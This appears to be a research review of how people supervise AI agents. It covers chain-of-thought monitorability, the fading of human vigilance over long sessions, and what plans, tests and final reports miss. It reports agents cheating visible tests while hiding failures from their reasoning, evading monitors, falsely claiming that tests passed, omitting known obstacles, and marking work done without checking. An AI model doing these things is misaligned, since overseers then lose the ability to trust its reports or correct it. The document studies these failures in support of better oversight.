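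OpenAI's model card for GPT-6 Astra reports "a substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models, according to the technology news site The Stack. Google DeepMind has acknowledged that its Gemini 4 Argon is also less monitorable than earlier versions, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's results. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties AISI tracks are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

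Models can now do much more without writing out their reasoning. In AISI's tests, according to 凤凰网, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without written working. The previous best among the models tested was about 6 minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* used a broader set of tasks and estimated a likely range of 15 to 40 minutes, with much uncertainty. The same researchers had earlier predicted that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028.

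These tests measure what a model can do without writing, and it may still write out its reasoning when allowed to. But if a model can do half an hour's worth of work without writing it out, it can settle many more questions about a request before its first visible sentence. A supervisor who found last year's agents open about their assumptions shouldn't expect the same of a new model without checking. Models can also evade monitoring deliberately, although OpenAI says that its evidence of this for Astra comes largely from tests that told the model to evade it.

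### Training for informative reasoning

If training can make reasoning less informative, it can probably also make it more informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* turns the condition I(Z;O|X) > 0 into a training target. For each prompt, the model writes several chains of thought, each with an output. The method scores each chain by how much more likely its output is after that chain than after the others. "I'll export the active customers" would score close to zero, because it fits a list based on logins and a list based on payments equally well. A chain that stated which definition of "active" it used would score higher.

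The method concentrates on the least informative chains of reasoning, so a model can't do well by improving reasoning that was already clear. It also penalizes the model if a given chain starts to lead to different outputs, to discourage it from giving ordinary words new, private meanings. The training uses no monitor, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy one.

The researchers trained GPT-OSS-120B to write shorter reasoning, which saves money but tends to remove detail. On one set of science questions, its average monitorability score fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. Their method then recovered 56.3% of that loss while keeping 80.2% of the savings in length. On competition maths, it recovered 23.6% of the loss.

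They also repaired a smaller coding model whose training had taught it to leave failures out of its reasoning. Before the repair, a monitor reading the reasoning caught 1.4% of the programs that passed the visible tests by cheating. Afterwards it caught 37.4%, while false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. When they instead rewarded the model only for writing more, its reasoning reached about the same length, but the monitor caught only 3.9% of the cheating programs. The extra information therefore came from the content of the reasoning rather than its length, although the monitor still missed most of the cheating.

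For the manager with the customer list, the method should produce reasoning with more information about what the export will contain. It can't ensure that the reasoning includes the definition of "active", because the training doesn't take into account which part of the output the manager cares about. Language models did the monitoring and scored the text in these experiments, so we don't yet know whether people would catch more misunderstandings by reading the reasoning.

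## Why attention to the reasoning falls over a long session

Even informative reasoning can't help a supervisor who has stopped reading it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that one error can influence several later steps, so missing a line in a long session can have serious consequences.

Suppose a manager spends an afternoon supervising an agent as it tidies a company's customer database. At one o'clock the manager reads every line and corrects a misunderstanding about duplicate addresses. At four o'clock the agent writes, "No orders since 2024, so I'll delete these accounts." The manager knows that some of those customers hold valid gift cards, but misses the line and doesn't object.

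At least four things could have caused this. The manager has been watching for three hours (time on task). The agent writes too much text to read (volume). It has done well since lunch, so checking it seems unnecessary (trust). Almost every line so far has been right, so the manager doesn't expect a wrong one (rarity). These tend to occur together in a real session, but an experiment could separate them.

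| Cause | What the manager may be doing at four o'clock | A change that would test this |
|---|---|---|
| Time on task | Looking at the line without taking it in | Show the same line at one o'clock |
| Volume of text | Skimming, or skipping to the end | Put the line in a much shorter trace |
| Trust from earlier success | Answering email, because the agent seems reliable | Have the agent fail visibly just beforehand |
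| Rarity of errors | Reading the line without considering that it might be wrong | Make errors more common throughout the session |

A manager's trust in an agent is different from the rarity of its errors, although an agent that rarely makes mistakes will usually earn trust. Trust depends on the errors the manager has noticed, which may be fewer than the agent has made. Rarity also affects people who have no machine to trust, such as a radiologist looking for cancer.

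### More text than there is time to read

At 240 words a minute, an ordinary speed for an adult, a manager can read 14,400 words in an hour. If the agent writes 20,000 words in that hour, a manager who reads without stopping will be 5,600 words behind when it finishes and will need about 23 more minutes to catch up.

This allows no time for opening a file, looking up a term or thinking about what a sentence implies. If checking the text while reading halves the manager's speed, the 20,000 words take 167 minutes, or nearly three hours for one hour of the agent's work.

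Even a well-rested manager with 20 minutes to spare can read only 4,800 words, or 24% of the text. If they picked passages at random, they would have a 24% chance of seeing the sentence about deleting accounts. Skimming for important passages can improve the odds, but only if those passages look important.

A long session fills the screen with commentary, code, test results and tool output, even though users of hosted models usually see summaries that are much shorter than the full reasoning. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that people can't meaningfully review all this as fast as agents generate it, and that some of it changes or disappears before anyone looks. The supervisor also has a job to finish with the agent, so reading competes with the work that the agent was supposed to make easier. Their position paper draws on earlier research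 and doesn't measure how much people read.

### Four engineers and one spreadsheet task

In *I'm Not Reading All of That*, Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026) watched attention fall during a single task. They recruited four software engineers from a large company in the Philippines, with experience ranging from less than a year to more than ten. Each used a coding agent called Cline to write a script that would search a folder of Excel files for one with a "dashboard" sheet, copy some values in it and create a new workbook. The instructions were ambiguous, because "copy the values from column C to E" could mean copying three columns or copying column C into column E.

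All four engineers paid attention during planning. Three looked through the files before prompting the agent and then read its plan carefully. The fourth skimmed the plan to save time.

The engineers' attention dropped when Cline began to write and run code. Two of them looked around the room until Cline produced a result or asked a question. They also quickly asked for the next step while a lot of new text was still on the screen. A third engineer said, "I'm not reading all of that."

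At the end, the engineers mostly judged the spreadsheet, not the process behind it. Their comments included "It worked" and "I trust Cline". One engineer noticed that the output didn't match his expectations and gave the agent clearer instructions until it did. Nobody changed the code once the spreadsheet looked right.

The researchers then asked questions that the engineers had to answer without looking back. None knew how many functions the script contained. Two understood what the first function did, and two could analyse the code adequately and felt confident that it would handle unusual cases.

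A sample of four people is too small to establish much. Even if half of all engineers could have said how many functions there were, about 6% of groups of four would include nobody who could. Two of the four engineers understood the first function, which is compatible with a true figure anywhere from about 7% to 93%. There was also only one engineer at each level of experience, so any effect of experience can't be separated from differences between individuals.

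The study can't isolate the effect of time either. Planning came first, but it was also the phase in which Cline asked questions and the engineers' answers made a difference, whereas during execution they had little to do except watch. They might have lost interest just as quickly if execution had come first. Poor recall of the code also doesn't prove poor supervision, because an engineer can notice that the script copies the wrong column without knowing how many functions it has. The observations are more useful for describing how people stop reading. These engineers paid attention when the agent needed something from them, but not when it produced text that required no reply.

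### What practitioners say about skipping the reasoning

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) collected a larger set of reports. They interviewed 18 software practitioners who used AI agents and then surveyed 115. They asked mainly about how practitioners handle agents' requests for permission, but also about the reasoning that agents display.

In the survey, 67.0% said they checked the agent's reasoning trace, logs or trajectory to review its work. But 42.1% (45 of the 107 people who answered the later questions) said they sometimes cut this reading short or skipped it because of time, fatigue or information overload. Someone could give both answers if, for example, they read the reasoning on most days but skip it before a deadline.

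The interviews suggest some reasons for the 42.1%. Several people said the reasoning took too much time or attention, or that there was too much of it. One felt following it closely turned "a user benefiting from AI" into "more of a maintainer of AI". Another had seen the reasoning disappear once the final answer arrived. A third described having three hours to deliver something and deciding, "I'm not going to read anything."

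Trust also contributed to the decline. In the survey, 31.8% said they watched an agent less closely after it had performed reliably, while 70.1% said they watched more closely when the work was important or risky. Some of the decline is therefore a choice about where to focus, and people can reverse it when they think the work matters enough.

The 42.1% is limited evidence about long sessions. Salerno and colleagues combined time, fatigue and overload in a single answer, so we can't tell which matters most, and they didn't ask whether people skipped more in the third hour than in the first. They recruited through their own contacts, Reddit and social media, so the respondents may not be typical. The answers are also self-reported, and people may not notice all the reading they skip.

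The figures on permission requests concern how users handle approvals, not how much reasoning they read. A permission request stops the agent until the user decides whether it may, for example, run a command or change a file, whereas reasoning scrolls past without requiring a decision. In the survey, 33.6% said they had become less careful about these requests over time, which may mean over months of use. Salerno and colleagues also cite a report that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. That rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests may deserve approval.

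### Mackworth's clock

Psychologists have studied the effect of time on task since the Second World War. In 1943 Norman Mackworth investigated why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes his laboratory version of the job, in which people watched a clock hand move in regular steps against a plain background for two hours and reported the occasional double jump. Their detection rate fell steeply in the first half hour and more gradually after that, a decline known as the vigilance decrement.

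Later work suggests that the decline can start even sooner. *Underload on the Road* (McWilliams and Ward, 2021) reports that most of it happens in the first 15 minutes, and that performance then levels off over the next 30 to 90. The size of the decline depends heavily on the task. *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques* (Al-Shargie, Tariq and colleagues, 2019) cites a study in which target detection fell by 15% in 30 minutes of a monotonous task. With the same decline, someone who began by catching 80 of every 100 signals would be catching 68 half an hour later.

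These smooth curves describe groups. Hemmerich and colleagues note that individuals often don't follow them, and that some experiments find no decline. So a manager can't assume that their own attention will last for a quarter of an hour and then fail.

Trying harder to pay attention may not help much. Klein and Feltmate (2025) report in *The vigilance decrement* that Mackworth found urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, while a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline in vigilance.

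### Why watching gets harder

Researchers still disagree about why attention falls over a long session. In *Advances in vigilance research* (September 2026), Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek described this as a central question even after more than 75 years of work.

One explanation is that watching is demanding and depletes mental resources faster than people can restore them. In support of this, several studies have found that performance declines more on harder tasks, and lack of sleep makes the decline worse. Another explanation is that watching is too dull, so people's minds wander. Supporters of this view point out that people report more unrelated thoughts as a task goes on, and that making a task more varied or engaging can improve performance.

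These theories make conflicting predictions about what happens when a task becomes harder. Both may be partly right if people do best at a middle level of demand. Hemmerich and colleagues describe one study that found a clear decline at low and high levels of mental load but none in between, although another study did not reproduce this. An agent's trace could demand too much or too little of the manager, since a 400-line change to unfamiliar code may overload them and an hour of "Tests pass, moving to the next file" may bore them.

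In other theories, people keep the same mental resources throughout but direct less of them at the task. They may become worse at controlling their attention, or they may weigh the value of watching against everything else they could be doing. In the second case, a manager drifts off to answer email because watching keeps them from other useful work, perhaps without consciously deciding to. People may also continue to notice signals but become less willing to report them, which researchers can test by counting false alarms.

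Of this work, research on mind wandering is probably the closest to reading an agent's reasoning, because some of it uses text. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) reports estimates that people's minds wander between 24% and 60% of the time. People whose minds wander while reading understand less and react less to difficult passages. The paper also describes a theory that shallow reading leaves people with a poor understanding of the situation, which makes the next part less able to hold their attention. In the database example, a manager who missed why the agent divided the accounts into groups would find the next page harder to understand and more tempting to skip.

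### Trust in an agent that usually succeeds

When a machine has worked well, people can also come to rely on it uncritically and monitor it less than they should. Researchers call this complacency. It can happen even in a short session with a rested supervisor.

Gouraud and colleagues describe a classic experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues in which people without pilot training used a flight simulator. They had to keep the aircraft on course, manage its fuel and watch for faults in its systems. When they did all three jobs by hand, they detected more than 70% of the faults. When automation took over the fault monitoring and they had to notice its failures while still doing the other two jobs, they detected far fewer. This effect disappeared when watching the automation was their only job.

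This suggests that complacency is partly a decision about where to direct attention. People shifted their attention away from the automated job because they had other things to do. Supervisors of AI agents are usually in the same position, since they delegated the work to make time for something else.

Trust in an agent may return quickly after a visible failure. In Dissanayake and colleagues' coding experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task in which the agent's code had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed one correct task in between. In interviews before the experiment, one person described checking an AI system's work at first and then stopping: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

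The second figure comes from six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. The tasks also differed in difficulty, although the gap remained after adjusting for that. Across the whole study, participants caught about the same share of silent defects before a visible failure (39%) as after one (40%). If a failure does make people more careful, the effect may not last long.

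It often makes sense to check a reliable agent less. If an agent misunderstands one task in 100 instead of one in 10, there is much less to find by reading its reasoning. But supervisors don't know the true error rate. They only know about the errors someone has noticed.

Suppose the agent misunderstands 10 of every 100 tasks, and the manager catches four of these misunderstandings by reading its reasoning. Unless the other six cause trouble later, the agent's error rate seems to be 4%. Encouraged, the manager reads less and catches only two misunderstandings in the next 100 tasks. The agent now seems twice as reliable, although it makes as many mistakes as before.

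Over months, a loss of skill may add to the problem. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation that Mitchell and colleagues apply to AI agents. The more work a machine does, the less practice its operators get, and the less able they are to step in when it fails. A manager who no longer works with the customer database might forget about the gift cards, and then even close attention to the line about deleting accounts wouldn't help.

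### Rare errors and reluctance to object

The rarity of errors can change people's judgements even without automation. Klein and Feltmate describe a 1969 experiment in which people saw a row of six disks every two seconds and had to report when one disk was slightly larger than the others. The share of rows with a larger disk ranged from 2% to 36%. When larger disks were more common, people found a higher proportion of them but also raised more false alarms, apparently because they had become more willing to report one.

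A supervisor can miss more errors because they have become worse at telling a misreading from a sound step, or because they need more convincing before they object. Signal detection theory separates these causes with two rates. The hit rate, H, is the share of wrong steps the supervisor questions, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of sound steps they question.

The function z converts each rate into a position on the standard normal curve. For instance, z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Two formulas then give the supervisor's sensitivity, d′, and their criterion, c:

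d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2

A higher d′ means the supervisor is better at telling wrong steps from sound ones. A higher c means they are more reluctant to object, and a c of 0 means they have no bias toward or against objecting.

Suppose the manager questions 80% of the wrong steps and 10% of the sound ones early in their sessions, and these figures fall to 60% and 5% later in the sessions. The last two rows of the table show what would have happened if only one of the two measures had changed.

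| Situation | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the session | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Later in the session | 60% | 5% | 1.90 | 0.70 |
| If only sensitivity had changed | 77% | 12% | 1.90 | 0.22 |
| If only the criterion had changed | 64% | 4% | 2.12 | 0.70 |

The lower sensitivity alone would have reduced hits by three percentage points, and the higher criterion alone by 16. Most of the drop in this case therefore came from the manager's greater reluctance to object. Someone who looked only at the hit rate would probably have concluded that the manager could no longer spot the mistakes.

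The reluctance makes more sense when errors are rare. If one step in 1,000 is wrong, the manager's early standard leads to about 100 needless questions and an 80% chance of catching the mistake. The later standard cuts the needless questions to about 50 but lowers that chance to 60%. A manager who has already interrupted the agent dozens of times for nothing may well prefer the later standard, even though it would be a bad choice if the mistake meant deleting customers' accounts.

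These measures can mislead if people stop reading altogether. Klein and Feltmate point out that a period without any responses is hard to distinguish from a higher criterion combined with lower sensitivity. Suppose the manager keeps to the early standard but doesn't read a quarter of the steps. Hits then fall to 60% and false alarms to 7.5%, which gives a d′ of 1.69 and a c of 0.59. The manager would appear less perceptive and more reluctant to respond, although their sensitivity and criterion haven't changed for the steps they read.

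Psychologists have argued since 1963 about why detection declines during a long watch. That year, Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory concluded that people became more reluctant to respond, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found a fall in sensitivity, the ability to tell signals from other events. Some researchers thought the results differed because sensitivity falls mainly when events come quickly. Klein and Feltmate report that others have recently questioned how much sensitivity contributes to the decline. Hemmerich and colleagues describe one study that linked the decline to greater reluctance to respond, lower sensitivity and lapses of attention, but two later studies using the same approach confirmed only the reluctance and the lapses.

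The confusion comes partly from the standard tests. In *Beyond detection rate*, Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) note that many of these tests produce too few false alarms for researchers to calculate the two measures reliably. Researchers would have the same problem with a study that counted only the mistakes people missed in an agent's reasoning.

### From clock hands to reasoning

A misunderstanding in an agent's reasoning has no standard appearance, unlike a double jump on Mackworth's clock. People watching the clock knew exactly what a double jump looked like and could recognise one without thinking about what came before. To recognise a misunderstanding, the manager has to understand the sentence and remember the gift cards, and perhaps also something the agent said an hour earlier.

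It is hard to predict whether these differences make attention fade faster or more slowly. Understanding text takes more effort than watching a clock hand, which might tire people faster, but it may also be more interesting. A reader can pause and scroll back, which isn't possible when watching for a double jump of the clock hand. As the session continues, the manager also learns the agent's vocabulary and the structure of the work, which could make later mistakes easier to notice.

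The psychologist Peter Hancock has suggested that the decrement arises largely in laboratories, because experimenters impose a dull task whose outcome doesn't matter to the participants. Hemmerich and colleagues disagree, citing studies of military surveillance and automated driving in which performance also declined. Partly automated cars are a reasonable comparison with agents, since in both cases the machine does the work and a human has to step in when it goes wrong. McWilliams and Ward cite an analysis in which drivers needed to interact with such a car only once every 150 to 250 miles. In the studies they review, the decrement commonly appears as slower responses to dangerous events the longer people have been driving.

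The best evidence against a decline in attention comes from breast cancer screening. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) analysed the work of 360 experts who examined mammograms from more than a million women in England. Screening found cancer in only 0.82% of the women, yet the experts' detection rate didn't fall over as many as 200 women's mammograms without a substantial break, which took most experts more than two hours.

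The experts did change in other ways. The share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% at the start of a session to 3.24% by the 200th woman, mainly because they raised fewer false alarms. The average time they spent on each woman's mammograms fell from about 74 seconds to 55. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think the experts became more reluctant to recall women without becoming worse at recognising cancer.

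Greater reluctance to recall women did little harm here, probably because the experts began by recalling many with only slight signs of a problem, so they could become more selective without missing many cancers. In a similar Norwegian programme, cancer detection fell by about 5% over the first 100 cases, perhaps because the radiologists had started from a different threshold. By analogy, a supervisor who begins by questioning nearly everything can safely ease off a little, but one who starts with only a few objections can't.

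The screening experts also had advantages that many supervisors lack. They had years of training, knew that a missed cancer could cost a life, and could set their own pace and choose when to take breaks. Hemmerich and colleagues report that control over the pace can improve performance in vigilance tasks. A supervisor who reads a saved trace has that control, but one who watches text stream past while the agent works does not. Live supervision may therefore be more like monitoring a partly automated car, and reading a saved trace more like examining mammograms, though nobody seems to have tested the comparison.

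### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have measured how many errors in an agent's reasoning people miss as a session goes on. Dissanayake and colleagues came closest, but their participants were looking for defects in code and did better in the second half. Between the two halves, participants had seen the results of their first three tasks, and some said this had made them suspicious. Feedback reduced the decrement in Mackworth's experiments, so it could have hidden any effect of fatigue here. The six tasks were also short, and participants had to complete each one before moving on, which is more engaging than hours of watching.

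Some researchers use assumptions where evidence is missing. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) proposes a way to divide decisions between an AI system and a human expert who gets tired. In its simulations, human performance improves during a warm-up period and then declines along a curve the researchers chose. Such simulations are a reasonable way to test the method, but they can't show when a real person's attention would start to fall.

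In a direct experiment, researchers would show some supervisors a misreading early in the session and others the same misreading late. To isolate the effect of time on task, they would have to keep the amount of text, the agent's earlier successes and the number of errors the same for both groups, and give no one feedback on their performance. They would also have to record how often supervisors questioned sound steps and which parts of the text they looked at. Otherwise, the researchers couldn't tell whether the late group had failed to recognise the mistake, hesitated to object, or never read the line.

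## What plans, tests and final reports leave out when they replace reading

Supervisors who stop reading an agent's reasoning usually still check something. They may review the plan before the agent starts, or run the tests and read the final report when it finishes. These checks take much less time than reading the reasoning, but each misses some kinds of misunderstanding.

### How 17 developers supervise their agents

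*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers, held in July and August 2025. All used coding agents at work, 12 of them daily, and most had at least seven years of programming experience. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

The developers described four forms of oversight. Before giving an agent a task, they limited what it could do, which the researchers call a priori control. One developer kept a list of things the agent must never delete, while others used the default settings. In co-planning, developer and agent drafted a plan and divided the work into small tasks. In real-time monitoring, developers watched the agent and intervened if necessary, and in post hoc review they checked the result afterwards.

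Participants talked most about reviewing an agent's work afterwards and rarely monitored agents in real time. Most never chose to look at an agent's reasoning while it worked, and the few who did only glanced at it. They noticed trouble mainly from indirect signs, such as a run that took unusually long. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that the developers monitored so little because they gave their agents small tasks, which finished quickly and were fairly easy to check afterwards. Because the tasks were small, the study can't show how people supervise an agent that runs for hours.

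Catching a mistake early didn't always help, either. One developer found that an agent corrected halfway through "doesn't get back on track", so it was better to stop it, change the prompt and start again. Reading along would still let that developer stop a bad run early, but the work already done would be lost.

Participants put some of the effort they could have spent on monitoring into planning instead. One had learned not to leave an agent alone because it would make an important technical decision, forget it hours later and decide differently in another part of the project. Another asked agents about their plans, for instance why they needed two classes (units of code). A question like this can expose an assumption before any code depends on it.

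### Four rules of thumb for reviewing the result

Reviewing an agent's code is slow because the developer didn't write it and may understand it only superficially. Each correction also means another review, since the agent may have changed other parts of the code. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers coped by using four rules of thumb.

An agent may depart from its plan, so a supervisor who treats the plan as an accurate account of what the agent did can be wrong. One participant, who checked the plan and the result, said, "I don't care what it does in between." The plan may also be too vague to reveal a misunderstanding, for example if it only says "export the active customers".

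Developers also treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One argued that developers could ignore the code entirely if people took full responsibility for the tests and the tests captured everything the designer wanted. Those conditions are hard to meet, and tests the agent writes won't meet them if they repeat its misreading of the request.

A third heuristic is to skim the agent's output, explanations and summaries for anything odd. One participant compared the agent's work with its earlier reasoning to see whether "it did the right thing based on what it said". This comparison shows whether the agent followed its own interpretation of the task. But an agent that says it will select customers by login date, and then does so, would pass even if login date were the wrong criterion.

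Finally, developers trusted agents on unfamiliar subjects. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that the code "looked legit". Another gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident if they agreed. Agreement is weaker evidence when both agents make mistakes for the same reason. If two agents each misread 10% of requests for unrelated reasons, both will misread only 1% of requests, but if ambiguous words cause the misreadings, both could misread as many as 10%.

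Dhanorkar and colleagues defend the heuristics as "necessary adaptations" rather than laziness. Agents produce too much, too quickly, for anyone to examine everything, so people have to settle for a review that is good enough. One of the researchers initially saw the heuristics as risky shortcuts and another saw them as ways of coping. They resolved the disagreement by going back to what participants had said about their motives.

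The defence makes a convincing case that developers need some shortcuts, but it doesn't show that these four are good ones, and the researchers leave that question open. Participants did adjust their effort to the stakes. One approved every line of code in serious projects, while another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype. But interviews can't show how many mistakes get past these shortcuts. To find out whether a plan or a final report is a good substitute for watching the work, somebody has to compare it with what the agent did.

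### Plans and action logs in 5,851 coding sessions

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) makes this comparison for 5,851 sessions that developers recorded while working on their own projects, mostly with Claude Code. Only 670 sessions include any of the agent's thinking, and the typical passage is 40 characters long. Someone reviewing most of these sessions later would have had to rely on the agent's plans, comments and final report for its account of the work.

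The researchers reduced each plan, action log and final report to a sequence of actions of six types: reading, writing, running commands, using the network, organising the work, and everything else. They then measured how far the agent had departed from its plan:

divergence = 1 − LCS(plan, log)/|plan|

Here |plan| is the number of planned steps. LCS is the length of the longest common subsequence, the longest series of steps that appears in both the plan and the log in the same order, even if other steps come in between. Divergence is 0 if the log contains every planned step in the planned order, and 1 if it contains none.

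Suppose the agent that is replacing the old order service makes a plan with four steps.

| Planned step | Type of action | In the log, in order? |
|---|---|---|
| Read the old service's code | Reading | Yes |
| Write the new service | Writing | Yes |
| Run the tests | Running commands | Yes |
| Fetch some of the old service's replies for comparison | Using the network | No |

Three of the four planned steps appear in order, so divergence is only 1 − 3/4 = 0.25, even though the step the agent skipped is the one that could have revealed the missing orders at 23:59:59. Divergence measures how much of the plan the agent dropped or reordered, not how much those changes mattered.

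In the 2,646 sessions that had both a plan and a log, divergence averaged 0.357, and agents never carried out 27.7% of their planned steps. A developer who relies on the plan to know what the agent did can therefore be wrong about much of it.

These figures are rough. The comparison uses only the type of each action, so an agent that planned to read the accounts department's program but read some other file would seem to have followed its plan. A typical log also has 59 actions, compared with six steps in the plan, so some steps will match by chance. Both problems make divergence look too low. But the language model that extracted the plans sometimes added steps that were not in the agent's text (33 of the 171 checked by hand), which could make divergence look too high.

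Departing from a plan can be right, since an agent that discovers a problem with its plan should change it. The estimated odds that the developer would later change or remove the agent's code were the same at any level of divergence from the plan, although the margin of error allows for a decrease of about a quarter or an increase of about a third. Developers can also leave code alone because they haven't noticed what is wrong with it.

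### What the final reports mentioned

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich define omission as the share of logged actions that no claim in the final report refers to. Omission averaged 90.6% across 5,115 sessions.

A summary has to leave out most steps, as the researchers acknowledge, and the reports' brevity may explain most of this figure. A typical final report made four claims, and the method matched each claim to at most one action. Even "I ran the tests after every edit" would count as mentioning only one action. A report with four claims about a session with 59 actions could be counted as mentioning at most 6.8% of them, however well the agent wrote it.

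The researchers also gave a language model only the final report and asked it to list the types of action the agent had taken. Its lists scored 0.202 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score combines how much of the list was right with how much of the log it covered, so a short report lowers the score even when the list is accurate. For example, an error-free list of four actions from a log of 59 would score 0.127. Nobody tested human readers, and a developer who knows the project might work out more.

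How much a report left out was only weakly related to whether the session had gone well. The model recovered about as much of the log when the agent had departed from its plan as when it had followed it. Omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed the agent's code.

For a supervisor, a false claim in a final report is a bigger problem than a missing step. In one session, the agent reported that all tests passed, but the log shows that it had only read files and searched the text of the tests. In another, the agent reported creating a pull request (a proposal to merge code into a project), but it had only inspected existing work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich think that agents may well believe such claims. A supervisor can catch such a mistake without understanding the code, by checking the action log for the command that would have run the tests.

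The researchers tried to measure how often claims lacked support, but their method failed its validation. They used a language model to judge whether the log supported each claim that simple text matching couldn't settle. On 99 of these claims, the model agreed with a person only 56% of the time. The model accepted 67% of them and the person accepted 36%. The researchers therefore draw no conclusion from their overall estimate that 35.3% of claims were unsupported. The true figure is probably higher because the model was so lenient, but the person's judgements don't provide a reliable rate either, since the 99 claims were not a random sample of all claims.

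### Reports that resemble an abandoned plan

A final report can also describe what the agent meant to do instead of what it did. To look for this, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich calculated a repair index, which is the share of the report's actions that appear in the same order in the plan, minus the share that appear in the same order in the log. A positive index means the report resembles the plan more than the log.

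Suppose the final report on the order service lists all four planned steps, including the comparison that never happened. All four match the plan and three match the log, so the index is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. A supervisor who had approved the plan would find the report reassuring because it matches the plan, but the agent wrote both.

Reports did not generally lean towards the plan. The index had a median of zero and was positive in only 38.7% of the 2,327 sessions with all three records. But the index rose as agents departed further from their plans, with a correlation of 0.55. Reports usually matched the logs better when agents followed their plans exactly, and tended to resemble the plans more when agents departed from them the most.

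Part of this relationship follows from the definitions. The index can be positive only if some planned steps are missing from the log or out of order, because otherwise the log contains everything the report shares with the plan. The researchers adjusted for the lengths of the three records and kept 95% of the effect, but this adjustment doesn't remove the constraint. The correlation therefore probably exaggerates any tendency of agents to report their plans as if they had carried them out. Comparing a report with the log is still worthwhile when the agent has changed course, because the plan is then least useful as a check.

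### Obstacles that agents don't report

An agent can also leave out whatever prevented it from doing the work properly. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) covers this in a section called "Blocker Deception". GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work", according to the safety overview quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* gives a missing file as an example of an obstacle and reports that extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce these omissions.

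Agents often make assumptions because an obstacle kept them from checking. Suppose the agent building the new order service tries to open the accounts department's nightly program to see which times it requests, but the file isn't there. It follows the usual convention of excluding the end time and reports that the service is finished. The action log would contain the failed attempt to open the file, and the reasoning might contain something like "I can't see the nightly job, so I'll use the usual range." If the final report mentions neither, whether or not the agent meant to hide anything, the supervisor has no reason to suspect that it guessed.

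OpenAI compared new models with an older one in tests, so its finding doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary work. However, agents in Zeng and colleagues' benchmark also often reported failed work as complete. The improvement in Codex is encouraging because it suggests omitting obstacles is partly a reporting habit that instructions can change. A supervisor could probably get some of the same benefit by asking the agent what it couldn't open, run or find.

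### Changes without a check

An agent may report that a change is finished without having tried it. Khan and K S (2026), in *Soei*, examined 45 sessions from Khan's work with a coding agent, recorded between April and October 2026. They divided the sessions into episodes, each running from one human message to the next, and looked for any check the agent ran after its last code edit.

An estimated 23.4% of the 893 episodes with code edits ended without such a check (95% confidence interval 17.1% to 35.7%). Of the 322 to-do list items the agent marked as completed after making edits, 186 (57.8%) had no check between the edits and the mark. Some of these may have been checked later, since an agent might reasonably finish several items and then test them together.

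The definition of a check was generous enough to include running the changed program, compiling it or opening the page in a browser. Only 4.5% of the checks were formal tests. The researchers' first classification rules missed many informal checks and classed 42.1% of episodes as unchecked. The final rules lowered that share to 25.1%, and a correction for known errors lowered it to 23.4%.

Failed checks also counted, because the software recorded only that a check had run. Even a successful check may be unrelated to the supervisor's requirement, so the customer export based on logins would probably count as checked.

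These figures come from one developer and one product, so they aren't general rates. The developer could also have tested the code without the agent's help, which the logs wouldn't record. But the sessions show why people depend on final reports. The developer came back 195 times after more than half an hour of inactivity, typically after two and a half hours, when the obvious things to read are the final report and the to-do list. The action log is better evidence of whether a check followed the last edit, provided it includes the result of each action. In these sessions, 40 of 3,548 requested edits never succeeded, and a log listing only requests would make it look as if the agent had made them all.

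### Which misunderstandings each substitute can still reveal

Plans, tests and final reports reveal some misunderstandings better than others. The table compares them on three earlier examples: a customer list based on logins instead of payments, a guessed price for a child's aquarium ticket, and an order service that leaves out orders placed exactly at the end time.

| Substitute | Misread requirement: "active" means logged in | Unsupported assumption: a child's ticket costs $20 | Misread contract: the end time is excluded |
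|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Yes, if it defines "active" | Unlikely, because the agent guesses only after failing to find the price | Yes, if it specifies how the range ends |
| The agent's own tests | No | No | No |
| A test from someone who knows the correct result | Yes, if it includes a paying customer who hasn't logged in | Yes, but that person has to know the real price | Yes, if it includes an order at 23:59:59 |
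| Final report | Yes, if it gives the definition | Yes, if it calls the price an estimate | Yes, if it mentions the choice |
| Action log | Yes, to a reader who understands the database query | Yes, if the reader notices that no page showed the price | Yes, to a reader who understands the code |

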